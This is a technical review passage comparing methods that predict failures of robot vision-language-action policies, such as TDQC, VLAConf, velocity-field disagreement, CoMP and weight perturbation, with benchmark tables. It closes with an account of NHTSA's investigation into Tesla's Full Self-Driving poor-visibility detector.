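Gu and colleagues found that token probabilities detect failure poorly, which is consistent with the mixed results for OpenVLA's raw probabilities in other studies. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues agree that raw probabilities are not enough and show why with a two-step task. Only the first action affects success, and the policy always chooses the right one. At the second step, either of two actions is harmless. The demonstrator chose between them at random, so a policy that has learned the demonstrations perfectly gives each a probability of 0.5. Anyone who read this as confidence in the task would expect the policy to fail half the time, although it always succeeds.

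Despite this example, action probabilities may still contain information about success. A network trained on outcomes could learn to ignore the second step and use the first.

To test this, the researchers trained a recurrent network on the action probabilities alone. For OpenVLA, the network's input at every step is the ten highest probabilities in each dimension of movement. They call this a black-box method because it needs no access to internal features, although many providers of closed models might not return that many probabilities either. The table gives Brier scores on unseen tasks, averaged over 21 choices of tasks. The first column of scores is for a constant prediction equal to the policy's overall success rate, and "ordinary training" means labelling every step with the outcome.

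| Policy and test | Constant | Average probability | Network, ordinary training | Network, TDQC | AUROC with TDQC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.250 | 0.364 | 0.206 | 0.197 | 0.727 |
| OpenVLA, WidowX robot | 0.248 | 0.282 | 0.344 | 0.192 | 0.730 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.085 | 0.532 | 0.152 | 0.107 | 0.702 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.240 | 0.218 | 0.158 | 0.141 | 0.834 |
| π0-FAST, Franka robot | 0.250 | 0.294 | 0.243 | 0.228 | 0.574 |

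For OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, TDQC lowered the Brier score from 0.364 to 0.197. Ordinary training alone lowered it to 0.206, so about 95% of the improvement came from learning from outcomes and the rest from temporal differences. TDQC made a larger difference with UniVLA and on the physical WidowX arm, where ordinary training did worse than the constant.

The AUROC of 0.727 for OpenVLA on LIBERO-10 is slightly higher than the 0.695 SAFE-MLP achieved with internal features in the same study. At least for this model, the probabilities contain as much usable information as the features, but averaging the probabilities discards most of it. Tang and colleagues and *INSIGHT* built detectors from the same kind of data, and their results support the same conclusion.

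The evidence from the Franka arm is much weaker. The AUROC of 0.574 is close to chance, and the Brier score is only slightly better than that of the constant prediction. A recurrent network trained with TDQC on internal features reached an AUROC of 0.684 there. UniVLA succeeds in about 91% of its attempts, and no detector in the study beat the constant on it, though the constant has a slight advantage because it uses the test outcomes.

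A trained detector also does not transfer to another robot. When Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained the black-box network on OpenVLA's simulated rollouts and applied it to the WidowX arm, its AUROC was 0.537 and its Brier score was 0.413, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always reporting 50%. The detector learns how one model's probabilities behave in specific surroundings, so a developer needs labelled rollouts from each new robot.

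### Better probabilities, worse rankings

TDQC can also train the networks that read internal features, with uneven results. For π0 on LIBERO-10, it cut the recurrent network's Brier score from 0.172 to 0.097 and raised its AUROC from 0.650 to 0.829. On the Franka arm, it raised AUROC from 0.567 to 0.684. But AUROC fell on three of the six benchmarks, by about 0.04 for OpenVLA and UniVLA on LIBERO-10.

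The network that looks at one step at a time did worse. Compared with ordinary training, TDQC improved its Brier score on five of the six benchmarks but lowered its AUROC on all six. On the Franka arm, AUROC dropped from 0.588 to 0.512.

Part of the explanation may be how the researchers tuned the networks. For the detectors that read features, they chose settings that minimised the Brier score when training with TDQC and settings that maximised AUROC when training without it, so each version had an advantage on the measure used to tune it.

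The Brier score uses the detector's confidence at a given moment, while AUROC uses the highest failure score so far, because one threshold crossing is enough to raise an alarm. Networks trained with TDQC respond more sharply to brief changes. In one successful attempt to put soup and tomato sauce in a basket, the failure score rose around step 140, when the robot got stuck, and fell again around step 275, after it had recovered. A useful probability should behave like this, but a rule that stops the robot at the first high score would have ended this successful attempt. A robot with such a detector might do better to slow down or wait before giving up.

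Francis-Meretzki and colleagues also used the probabilities to choose between actions. At each step, OpenVLA generated ten possible movements, a simulator predicted the result of each, and the robot carried out the one most likely to succeed according to the detector. On three unseen tasks, this raised the success rate to 55%, compared with 50% when the detector had ordinary training. Both rates were higher than that of OpenVLA alone. Searching only when confidence was low avoided almost half of the extra computation and lowered the success rate only slightly. A physical robot would need a learned model of its surroundings to replace the simulator.

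### VLAConf and handing over to an expert

VLAConf, a method by Huang and colleagues, combines the two approaches to training data. It uses successful demonstrations to learn what is familiar, then uses a few successes and failures to turn familiarity into a probability.

It measures familiarity by training a network to predict coin flips. For every moment in the demonstrations, the researchers draw a random vector of +1s and −1s and train the network to predict it from the VLA's features. Because the vectors are random, the best prediction for a situation that appears n times is the average of its n vectors. This average tends toward zero as n grows, and its expected mean squared value is 1/n. A large output therefore indicates a situation that was rare among the successes. The network also receives the step number, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after the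 lift. Platt scaling then converts the score into a confidence.

On π0.5, a flow-matching successor to π0, VLAConf had a Brier score of 0.068 halfway through the attempt and an AUROC of 0.876. Always predicting the success rate in the calibration data gave a worse Brier score, 0.094, but a better ECE, 0.017 compared with VLAConf's 0.062.

Some of this accuracy may come from the step number. Failed attempts reach their halfway point at later steps, which are rare in successful demonstrations, and that alone could raise the detector's score. The results for OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO's Goal suite are consistent with this. With the step number, the Brier score fell from 0.089 before the robot moved to an almost perfect 0.007 halfway through, but without it, the Brier score stayed at 0.097. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a robot could not compute these figures live.

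They also recorded 151 attempts on a physical arm. The robot put a cup on a table in 48 of 50 attempts, put a toy duck in a cooker in 43 of 53 and folded a towel in 24 of 48. VLAConf's Brier scores on these tasks were 0.053, 0.155 and 0.271. Predicting each task's overall success rate for every attempt would have scored 0.038, 0.153 and 0.250, so VLAConf did not beat this constant prediction on any of the three tasks.

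The handover test measures whether VLAConf's confidence is useful for making a decision. When confidence was low, an expert policy replaced π0.5 for up to four short sequences of movements, after which π0.5 resumed control. The researchers ran 300 simulated attempts at the ten tasks in the Goal suite.

| When the expert helps | Attempts with help | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 88.7% |
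| At random | 9.0% | 89.7% |
| At a fixed time | 9.0% | 91.0% |
| When VLAConf's confidence is low | 10.0% | 94.7% |
| When VLAConf's confidence is low | 30.0% | 92.0% |
| At a fixed time | 27.3% | 94.0% |
| Always | 100% | 92.3% |

When VLAConf chose 30 of the 300 attempts for help, failures fell from 34 to 16. Random help in about as many attempts prevented only three failures, so it mattered which attempts got help. Helping in every attempt did slightly worse than helping in the 10% that VLAConf chose, perhaps because some handovers disrupted attempts that were going well, but the two confidence intervals overlap. When around 30% of attempts got help, a simple timer did better than VLAConf.

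Huang and colleagues selected exactly 10% of attempts by first running all of them without help and then ranking them by their highest risk score. A deployed robot would have to decide whether to ask for help during the attempt, using a threshold set in advance, and might ask more or less often than planned. The expert was another trained policy that could take over immediately, whereas a person would need time to notice the request and work out what was going wrong.

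## Ensembles and posterior estimates for flow-matching robot policies

SAFE, TDQC and VLAConf all learn from recorded failures. A policy's epistemic uncertainty might warn of failures without such recordings, because a robot seems more likely to fail where its demonstrations leave the right action unclear. In 2026, several research groups proposed ways to estimate this uncertainty for flow-matching policies such as π0.5 and SmolVLA, an open VLA with about 550 million parameters.

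### From noise to a chunk of actions

A flow-matching policy generates a chunk of future actions at once. SmolVLA's chunk has 50 actions of seven numbers each, or 350 numbers. During training, the program takes a recorded chunk x₁, draws random noise x₀ and mixes the two:

xₛ = (1 − s)x₀ + s·x₁, with s between 0 and 1.

The network receives the mixture, the value of s and the observation, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the recorded chunk, x₁ − x₀. When the robot acts, the policy starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted velocity v in small steps, usually ten:

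x ← x + v(x, s) / 10.

The network outputs a velocity at every step but never a probability.

An obvious substitute for token probabilities is to generate several chunks from different noise and measure how far they spread. But suppose the demonstrators picked up a mug by the handle half the time and by the rim the other half. A policy that has learned this perfectly will generate very different chunks and succeed with all of them. The law of total variance separates this kind of spread from ignorance:

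Var(a) = E_θ[Var(a | θ)] + Var_θ[E(a | θ)].

Here a is an action, θ is the network's weights, and the averages are over all weights that fit the training data. The first part is aleatoric, and the handle and the rim contribute to it. The second part is epistemic and measures how much the average action changes from one plausible set of weights to another. Lee and Har (2026) point out in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* that sampling from one policy keeps the weights fixed, so the result mainly reflects the first part.

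In practice the spread can also reflect ignorance, because a policy's actions may scatter when it has to extrapolate. In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) tested the entropy score that FIPER computes from sampled actions. When SmolVLA had no demonstrations for seven of ten tasks, the score had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the lack of demonstrations. When every task had some demonstrations, the correlation dropped to 0.21. A wide spread alone therefore cannot distinguish a policy with several good options from one with none.

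### Disagreement between velocity fields

Two policies trained on the same demonstrations tend to agree where demonstrations are plentiful and may differ where they are sparse. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) measure this difference with a score called velocity-field disagreement (VFD).

Let pᵢ be the distribution of chunks that model i generates for the current observation, and p̄ the average of these distributions over M models. The epistemic uncertainty is approximately

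I ≈ (1/M) Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The average KL divergence of the models from their combined distribution equals total entropy minus average entropy, the standard formula for ensembles. If every model picks up a mug by the handle half the time and by the rim the other half, all the divergences are zero, however widely the samples spread.

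The average p̄ is awkward to work with, but KL is convex in its second argument, which gives an upper bound that involves only pairs of models:

I ≤ (1/M²) Σᵢⱼ KL(pᵢ ‖ pⱼ).

Calculating these divergences from the likelihoods of individual chunks would be too expensive for a policy with hundreds of outputs. Römer and colleagues prove that the velocities are enough:

KL(p₁ ‖ p₂) = ∫₀¹ [s / (1 − s)] · E‖u₁(xₛ) − u₂(xₛ)‖² ds,

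where u₁ and u₂ are the two velocity fields and xₛ is a point on one of the first model's paths. The proof starts from the fact that both models begin with the same noise, so their divergence is zero at s = 0. The final divergence is therefore the integral of its rate of change. Probability flows along the velocity field without appearing or vanishing, and from this the researchers derive the rate

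E[(u₁ − u₂) · (∇log p₁ − ∇log p₂)].

For the straight paths used in training, ∇log p = (s·u − x) / (1 − s). Subtracting the two gradients cancels x and leaves s / (1 − s) times u₁ − u₂. Multiplying by the other u₁ − u₂ gives the squared difference.

The formula gives the correct answer in a simple case where the divergence is known. Suppose each model generates a single number from a normal distribution with variance 1, with mean a for one model and b for the other. Their velocities differ by (a − b)(1 − s) / (1 − 2s + 2s²), and the integral equals (a − b)² / 2, which is the KL divergence between the two distributions. A ten-step sum gives 0.498(a − b)², so a coarse solver loses little accuracy here.

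The weight s / (1 − s) is 0 at the start, 1 halfway and 9 at s = 0.9, the last point a ten-step solver evaluates. Disagreement between the models gets more weight at late steps because little noise is left to obscure it. Dropping the late steps worsened failure detection more than dropping the early ones.

With two models, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a small batch of noise samples for each model.
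2. At every solver step, compute both models' velocities at all the points on both models' paths.
3. Average the squared differences, multiply by s / (1 − s), and add the result to a running total.
4. Move each point along its own model's velocity, and continue until the chunks are complete. The total divided by the number of steps is the score.

To monitor a moving robot, Römer and colleagues follow only the paths generated by the policy controlling it and compare the two models' velocities at four of the ten steps. They obtain the two models by fine-tuning one pretrained policy twice on the same data in different orders, since pretraining two from scratch would take too much compute. Both models can therefore learn the same mistake from their shared data, in which case comparing their velocities would not reveal it.

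### Detecting failures with two policies

Römer and colleagues set each threshold using 10 or 20 successful rollouts per task and no failed ones. In Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block onto a target, test conditions matched the training conditions. LIBERO-Plus changes features such as lighting and camera position, and the physical robot worked among unfamiliar objects such as fruit and a pan. The last two columns of the table give balanced accuracy for their detector and for the best of the four competing detectors in each test.

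| Test | Policy's success rate | Failures detected | Successes flagged | VFD | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 20% | 38% | 11% | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 49% | 92% | 34% | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Physical robot | 56% | 60% | 13% | 0.73 | 0.70 |

VFD averaged 0.72 over the three tests, 0.08 more than logpZO, the next best detector. Its lead was smaller in the two tests with unfamiliar conditions, where a different detector came close in each. On the physical robot, logpZO detected 90% of failures but also flagged about half of the successes as failures. Its correct alarms came earlier, on average 14% of the way through the longest rollout, compared with 51% for VFD. VFD did worst on the task of putting a Lego brick in a drawer, where it detected only 30% of the failures.

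If the policy on the physical robot failed in 5% of attempts instead of 44%, and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, only about one alarm in five would correspond to an actual failure.

Römer and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between a task's average uncertainty and the policy's failure rate on that task, which they call calibration. VFD reached 0.71 for SmolVLA, 0.53 for X-VLA and 0.44 for FastWAM, a larger model also trained to predict video. This correlation measures only how well VFD ranks hard tasks above easy ones. To turn VFD into a probability of success, a developer would have to fit it to known outcomes, including failures.

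### Choosing which demonstrations to collect

The same score can be used before the robot fails, to choose which demonstrations a person should give. Römer and colleagues' method, SAVE, computes VFD for the first camera images of many possible starting scenes and averages it by task. It then samples tasks at random, favouring uncertain ones, and selects the most uncertain scene in each for a person to demonstrate. After every round, it fine-tunes both policies on a mixture of old and new data.

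A physical arm had to put a bowl on a plate, stack a bowl and put a Lego brick in a drawer. With 150 demonstrations chosen this way, its average success rate was 47%, with partial credit for completed stages. The best alternative, apparently random selection, reached 39%. Each evaluation had 30 rollouts, so chance could account for the eight-point gap.

The evidence from simulation is stronger. On Push-T, which was practical to repeat ten times, SAVE did better with VFD than with GU, the next best uncertainty score, in nine of the ten runs. GU fits a Gaussian to the actions that the two policies generate from the same noise. On LIBERO's long tasks, SmolVLA reached 66.1% with VFD, 61.0% with GU and 52.6% with random selection.

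When Keller and colleagues repeated the SmolVLA experiment with the published code, VFD ended at 61.9%, GU at 64.4% and random selection at 54.7%. Choosing uncertain scenes helped in both studies, but VFD outperformed GU only in the original.

### A Gaussian over the last layer

A second policy takes hours to train and uses as much memory as the first. The Laplace approximation instead estimates how far a single policy's weights could move without fitting the training data much worse. It places a Gaussian around the trained weights, narrow in directions where the training loss rises steeply and wide where the loss is nearly flat. Its covariance is the inverse of the loss's curvature. Calculating the curvature for hundreds of millions of weights is impractical, so researchers usually treat only the last layer as uncertain.

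In SmolVLA and π0.5, the last layer multiplies a vector of features φ by a matrix of weights to produce the velocity. The curvature then depends only on the features in the training data, and the variance of one velocity component is

φᵀΣφ, with Σ = (Σₙ φₙφₙᵀ + λI)⁻¹,

where the sum runs over the training examples and λ is a small constant for regularisation. If there is one feature, it equals 1 in 999 training examples, and λ is 1, the variance for another example with that value is 1/1,000. If the feature was always 0 in training and is now 1, the variance is 1.

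This variance applies to the velocity at one solver step. The robot carries out the finished chunk, so the method must also calculate how uncertainty accumulates over all the steps. BayesDiff, an earlier method for diffusion models, carries a mean and a variance from step to step. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that BayesDiff's reported uncertainty shrinks toward zero as the solver takes more steps.

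### BayesDiff's missing correlation

Suppose the true velocity differs from the predicted one by an unknown constant δ with variance σ², and the solver takes T steps of length 1/T. Each step adds the same error, δ/T, so the total error is δ, with variance σ². BayesDiff in effect treats the errors at different steps as independent. Each step then adds a variance of σ²/T², for a total of only σ²/T.

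In general, the researchers prove that BayesDiff's total variance is at most

e²ᴸ · σ²_max / T,

where L limits how quickly the velocity changes from one point to another and σ²_max is the largest total variance of the velocity. In a two-dimensional toy model with T = 100, BayesDiff reported 1/46 of the reference variance, which the researchers had measured by drawing 4,000 sets of weights and running the solver with each. Doubling the number of steps halved BayesDiff's figure. A developer who refined the solver to get more accurate actions would therefore see the uncertainty fall, even though the policy had learned nothing new.

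The missing term is the correlation between the weights and the partly finished chunk. A policy uses the same weights throughout, so a chunk that has already drifted because of an error in those weights will go on drifting the same way. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues' correction, coherent moment propagation (CoMP), keeps track of this correlation. If P is the covariance of the chunk and C its covariance with the weights, both starting at zero, each step updates them as

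C′ = AC + BΣ,

P′ = APAᵀ + ACBᵀ + BCᵀAᵀ + BΣBᵀ.

A describes how a small change in the chunk carries over to the next step, and B describes how a change in the weights affects that step. In the constant-error example, A is 1 and B is 1/T. With two steps and σ² = 1, the first step gives C = 0.5 and P = 0.25. The second gives P = 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1, which is correct. Without the two middle terms, the result would be 0.5. With the correction, the upper bound becomes e²ᴸ · σ²_max, which does not depend on the number of steps.

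The method has two versions. CoMP-EKF calculates A from derivatives and so treats each step as linear. CoMP-UKF sends a set of slightly shifted chunks through the real network and measures where they end up. For a chunk of D numbers, it needs 2D + 1 such chunks, or 701 for SmolVLA.

The last layer's features may lack the relevant information, because training keeps only what helps to predict the velocity. The researchers therefore use an "augmented head", which adds the policy's internal representations of the images, instruction and robot state to the last layer's input. The added inputs get weights of zero, so the actions stay the same, but the uncertainty in those weights contributes to the uncertainty estimate.

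### CoMP on three benchmarks

On robomimic, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, BayesDiff recovered 6% to 23% of the reference variance, depending on the task, while CoMP was within 0.2% of the reference. The reference uses the same Gaussian over the last layer as CoMP, so this result confirms that CoMP calculates the variance correctly but doesn't test whether the Gaussian describes the policy's epistemic uncertainty well.

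BayesDiff's ranking of scenes also changed with the number of steps, so a monitor could not correct for this by lowering its threshold, as it could for a constant error in scale. Of the ten most and ten least uncertain scenes in each task, according to the reference, BayesDiff placed at most 40% correctly, and CoMP placed 77% to 93%.

Experiments in RoboLab, another simulator, used increasingly vague instructions, such as "Put the fruit in the bowl" in place of a sentence naming a yellow banana and a red bowl. Uncertainty hardly changed with the ordinary last layer, but with the augmented head it rose for CoMP and most other estimators as the instructions became vaguer. The rise may be a response to unfamiliar wording more than to ambiguity, since the RoboLab data used to fit the Gaussian contained only the most specific instructions.

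The researchers tested failure detection on robomimic with altered starting positions and on nine LIBERO-90 tasks that π0.5 had not been trained on. The table gives balanced accuracy. All estimators except the pair of trained policies use the augmented head. "Many weight samples" means drawing 225 or 141 last layers from the Gaussian and comparing the resulting actions, which takes as many network evaluations as CoMP-UKF.

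| Estimator | robomimic | LIBERO-90 |
|---|---|---|
| BayesDiff | 0.740 | 0.664 |
| CoMP-EKF | 0.760 | 0.679 |
| Many weight samples | 0.772 | 0.763 |
| CoMP-UKF | 0.773 | 0.794 |
| VFD with two trained policies | 0.831 | – |

CoMP-UKF improved on BayesDiff in both tests, but on robomimic it did no better than drawing many samples. The two trained policies were almost six points ahead there, perhaps because they can differ in every layer.

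Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues also used the scores to choose demonstrations for SmolVLA on LIBERO. With ten solver steps, CoMP-UKF raised the success rate by an average of 3.5 percentage points over random selection, and BayesDiff raised it by 2.7. With 50 steps, CoMP-UKF raised it by 3.7 points, while BayesDiff lowered it by 2.9. These are averages over five trained policies whose results vary by two to four points, so the small differences mean little. BayesDiff's decline, however, matches the proof's result.

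### Adding noise to the weights

Lee and Har avoid both a second policy and a fitted Gaussian. Their method, perturbation-based failure detection (PFD), makes slightly altered copies of the policy by adding random numbers to selected weight matrices:

W′ = W + (σ / √d) · ABᵀ.

A and B are tall, narrow matrices of random numbers, d is the number of inputs to the layer, and σ sets the strength of the change. For π0.5, A and B have 64 columns, so each change requires far fewer random numbers than changing every weight separately. The method changes the part of the model that processes images and language, and keeps the same changes for a whole attempt.

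At each decision, the original policy and four altered copies start from the same noise, so any difference between their actions comes from their weights. The score is the variance across the five action chunks, averaged over all the values in a chunk and then over the last five decisions. The robot carries out only the original policy's actions.

Lee and Har tested PFD on 6,000 rollouts from LIBERO-PRO, which changes the objects' positions, their appearance or the surroundings. PFD's average AUROC was 0.866, against 0.814 for the spread of sampled actions, 0.843 for FIPER's entropy score and 0.736 for RND, FIPER's measure of unfamiliarity. PFD beat the spread of sampled actions in all 12 groups of tests, which supports the argument for varying the weights rather than the noise. The entropy score beat PFD in six of the 12.

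Lee and Har tested a physical arm with a black cup after its policy had learned to put a green one in a box. Over 50 attempts, RND had an AUROC of 0.948 and PFD had 0.862. They suggest that unfamiliarity, which RND measures, predicts failure better when a robot has learned only one task.

The best noise strength, σ, varies between robots and models. For π0.5, it was 0.6 in simulation but 0.1 on the physical arm, where a value of 0.3 lowered the AUROC to 0.400, worse than chance. Unlike the Laplace approximation, PFD does not use the training data to determine which weights can vary, so σ must be tuned by trial and error. Lee and Har chose it by comparing successful and failed attempts, including ten failures on the physical arm. PFD needs no training, but tuning σ this way requires some failed attempts.

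Römer and colleagues tried a similar shortcut by replacing VFD's second policy with a noisy copy of the first. Balanced accuracy on their physical robot was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a trained second policy using the same amount of computation. Adding noise only to the part that generates actions gave a balanced accuracy of at most 0.62, so much of the useful disagreement seems to come from the part that processes images and language.

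### Measuring distance from the demonstrations

If disagreement between policies is a sign that demonstrations are scarce, a program could look for nearby demonstrations directly. Keller and colleagues do this with a kernel-variance head, which compares the policy's internal representation z of the current observation with the representations of its training demonstrations. The similarity of two observations is

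k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ℓ²),

which is 1 for identical observations and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by ℓ. The uncertainty is

u(z) = 1 − k(z, Z)(K + λI)⁻¹k(Z, z),

where k(z, Z) lists the similarities to all the demonstrations, K contains the similarities between the demonstrations, and λ is a small constant. Far from every demonstration, u is close to 1. With a single demonstration at a similarity of 0.5, it is about 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, and at the demonstration itself it is nearly 0. K prevents double counting, so ten almost identical demonstrations lower the uncertainty little more than one does.

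The researchers built one version, KV-CTX, on the vision-language part of SmolVLA and another, KV-DEC, on the part that generates actions. On LIBERO's long tasks, the rank correlation between uncertainty and failure rate was 0.77 for KV-CTX and 0.75 for both KV-DEC and VFD. When KV-CTX chose the demonstrations in SAVE, SmolVLA's success rate reached 65.7%, slightly above the rates with GU and VFD. Scoring with KV-CTX took about one GPU-minute per round, while VFD needed 44, mostly to fine-tune the second policy.

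Because each head needs little compute, the researchers attached a separate one to each of the two cameras, the instruction and the robot's state. In one test, they shifted the robot's reported gripper position by three centimetres. The head for the robot's state separated altered from normal observations perfectly, while VFD had an AUROC of 0.62 and KV-CTX did no better than chance. Separate heads could therefore help a person see which input to check. But when an instruction from another task mentioned objects that weren't in the scene, all four heads did no better than chance, because each input was familiar on its own. KV-CTX, KV-DEC and VFD, which respond to combinations of inputs, detected the mismatch with AUROCs of 0.93 to 1.00.

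### Cost, failure data and access

The table compares the four methods as their developers used them. The times are for SmolVLA, but come from different graphics cards.

| Method | Preparation | Added work per decision | Failures used | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VFD | Fine-tune a second policy | 89 milliseconds | None | Trainable weights and training data |
| CoMP-UKF | Fit a Gaussian to the last layer | 3.4 seconds in total | None | Internal features and representative data |
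| PFD | Choose the strength of the noise | Four more runs of the policy | A few, to choose the strength | Editable weights |
| Kernel-variance head | Process the demonstrations once | About 0.1 seconds for KV-CTX | None | Internal features and training data |

Computing time depends as much on the settings as on the method. Römer and colleagues' monitoring version of VFD adds 89 milliseconds, while Keller and colleagues' full version takes about 4.7 seconds per scene. Reported times for fitting a last-layer Gaussian also differ. Römer and colleagues needed about five hours for SmolVLA, ten times as long as fine-tuning a second copy for one round, and the result ranked tasks less well. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues, who used a different approximation of the curvature, needed 1.8 hours, compared with 6.5 for training another policy. CoMP-UKF is too slow for most robots to use at every decision,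 but speed matters less when choosing demonstrations.

None of the four methods works with a closed policy that returns only actions. Comparing sampled actions does.

### When ignorance predicts failure

All four methods assume that a robot tends to fail where its training data are sparse. Keller and colleagues tested this most directly and found that it held across tasks. But counting the demonstrations for each task gave a rank correlation of 0.82 with failure, at least as good as any of the uncertainty scores. The scores are still useful because a count isn't available for a new task or scene. However, high correlations across tasks are easy to achieve when some tasks have no demonstrations.

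Predicting which attempts at the same task will fail is much harder. After SmolVLA had received some demonstrations for every task, the researchers ran it three times from each of 500 starting scenes. Scores computed before the robot moved had within-task AUROCs of 0.61 for KV-DEC, 0.57 for KV-CTX, 0.55 for VFD and 0.54 for GU. About 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated attempts from the same scene. A score computed from the first camera images is the same for all three attempts, so it cannot predict this variation, whether it comes from a slipping grasp or random noise in the policy.

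A score computed during the attempt can respond after something has gone wrong. When the researchers moved the target six centimetres partway through, VFD and the two main kernel heads distinguished the next 50 steps from an undisturbed run with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.80. For a sudden push to the arm, the AUROCs were 0.85 to 0.88. The researchers did not check whether the warning would come early enough to prevent a failure.

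The scores predicted failure better when the scenes within a task differed in ways that affected the policy's performance. Keller and colleagues reworded instructions, covered objects, added image noise and blacked out the wrist camera, among other changes. Within-task AUROCs rose to between 0.75 and 0.79. With the wrist camera blacked out, SmolVLA never succeeded, and the scores detected the change almost perfectly.

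Unfamiliar conditions can also be harmless. Mild image noise raised the wrist camera's score but did not measurably reduce the success rate. Among the changes that KV-DEC detected almost perfectly, some lowered the success rate by less than 20 percentage points and others caused complete failure. Several scene changes that it detected only moderately well lowered it by about 40 points.

Push-T shows the opposite problem. The conditions were familiar, yet the policy failed in 80% of its attempts, and VFD missed 62% of those failures. Some of the missed failures may have been slips, and in others both policies may have learned the same bad movement.

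Lee and Har describe an attempt in which π0.5 picked up a bowl and put it where the plate had been during training, although the plate had since been moved. PFD raised an alarm. But in another group of tests with moved objects, where the policy succeeded 21% of the time, PFD's AUROC was only 0.640. This could be because the policy was repeating a memorised movement, which small changes to the weights may leave intact.

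Kernel-variance heads have the same weakness by design. Their uncertainty estimates are low near any training demonstration, even if the policy never learned to perform the demonstrated task. A detector trained on outcomes, such as SAFE, has an advantage on these failures as long as its training data include similar ones.

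## Tesla's detector of poor visibility under federal investigation

Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes using cameras alone, and the driver must supervise it. Its "degradation detection system" is meant to detect when glare, fog or airborne dust has impaired the cameras and to warn the driver in time. In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating crashes in which FSD may have failed to do this. Unlike the NTSB, which investigated the Tempe crash, NHTSA can seek a recall.

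### A judgement about the cameras

An object detector estimates how likely it is that images show an object, such as a stopped car, while a degradation detector estimates whether the images are good enough to support that estimate. The difference matters most when the object detector finds nothing, because it can give the same output for an empty road and a road hidden by glare. Ferdous recommended a similar image-quality check for vision-language models.

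Suppose there is a 1% chance that a stopped car is ahead. The object detector misses 1% of such cars in clear conditions and 80% in heavy glare. If m is the miss rate and false detections are negligible, Bayes' rule gives

P(car | nothing found) = 0.01m / (0.01m + 0.99).

The resulting probability is about 0.0001 in clear conditions and 0.008 in glare, which is 80 times as high, even though the object detector's output is the same in both. Under the illustrative threshold used for the Tempe crash, braking is worthwhile above a probability of about 0.001, so the car should drive on in clear conditions and brake in glare.

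The car's estimate of the glare may be uncertain. If it assigns probability g to heavy glare, the miss rate becomes 0.8g + 0.01(1 − g), and the risk reaches 0.001 when g is only about 11%. A car that waits until its cameras are probably impaired therefore waits too long. It can use a threshold this low reliably only if g is calibrated.

NHTSA's documents do not explain how Tesla's detector works. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, the agency asks for the software's logic and the confidence value that triggers each alert. It also asks for the training data and classification thresholds of two versions, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", which suggests that both are trained classifiers.

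### From four crashes to nine

Four crashes prompted NHTSA to open the investigation on 17 October 2024 as a preliminary evaluation, PE24031. On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the document that opened the analysis, it covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

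The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. The victim was a pedestrian, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the detector the next day.

In the crashes NHTSA has reviewed, the detector missed common conditions that had impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. The agency found more such crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each of these FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

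These are NHTSA's observations about particular crashes. The agency is also concerned more broadly that both the original detector and the updated one fail to recognise poor visibility or warn drivers appropriately, but it has not concluded that this is a defect and still called it an "alleged defect" in its July letter. In the same letter, NHTSA said that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they were responsible for intervening.

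NHTSA must conduct an engineering analysis before it can pursue a recall, as Just Auto explains, but it can also close the case without a recall. Tesla did not immediately respond to Bloomberg News's request for comment when NHTSA announced the upgrade in March, according to *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in Transport Topics.

The investigation was still open in August. Tesla had until 12 August to answer the 24 requests in the July letter, but asked for more time to compile some of the material. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those about the nine crashes, the alert thresholds and the reduction of false alarms. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (2026), an article from the Chinese motoring account 试驾备忘录, described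 the investigation as ongoing on 5 December, but it is weak evidence of the current status because it was generated by AI. Tesla may ask NHTSA to keep confidential business information out of the public file, so the public might not learn the detector's thresholds or error rates even if Tesla answers in full.

### Tesla's estimate of its update

Tesla told NHTSA that the updated detector "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. This is a weaker claim than saying the update would have prevented them, since a slightly earlier alert might not have given the driver enough time. Tesla did not identify an effect in the other six crashes.

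Nine crashes are too few for a reliable estimate of how often the update would help. Even if they were a random sample of crashes in poor visibility, three out of nine would be compatible with a true share from about 7% to 70%. In March 2026, almost two years after Tesla began work on the update, NHTSA did not know when the company had deployed it or which cars had it.

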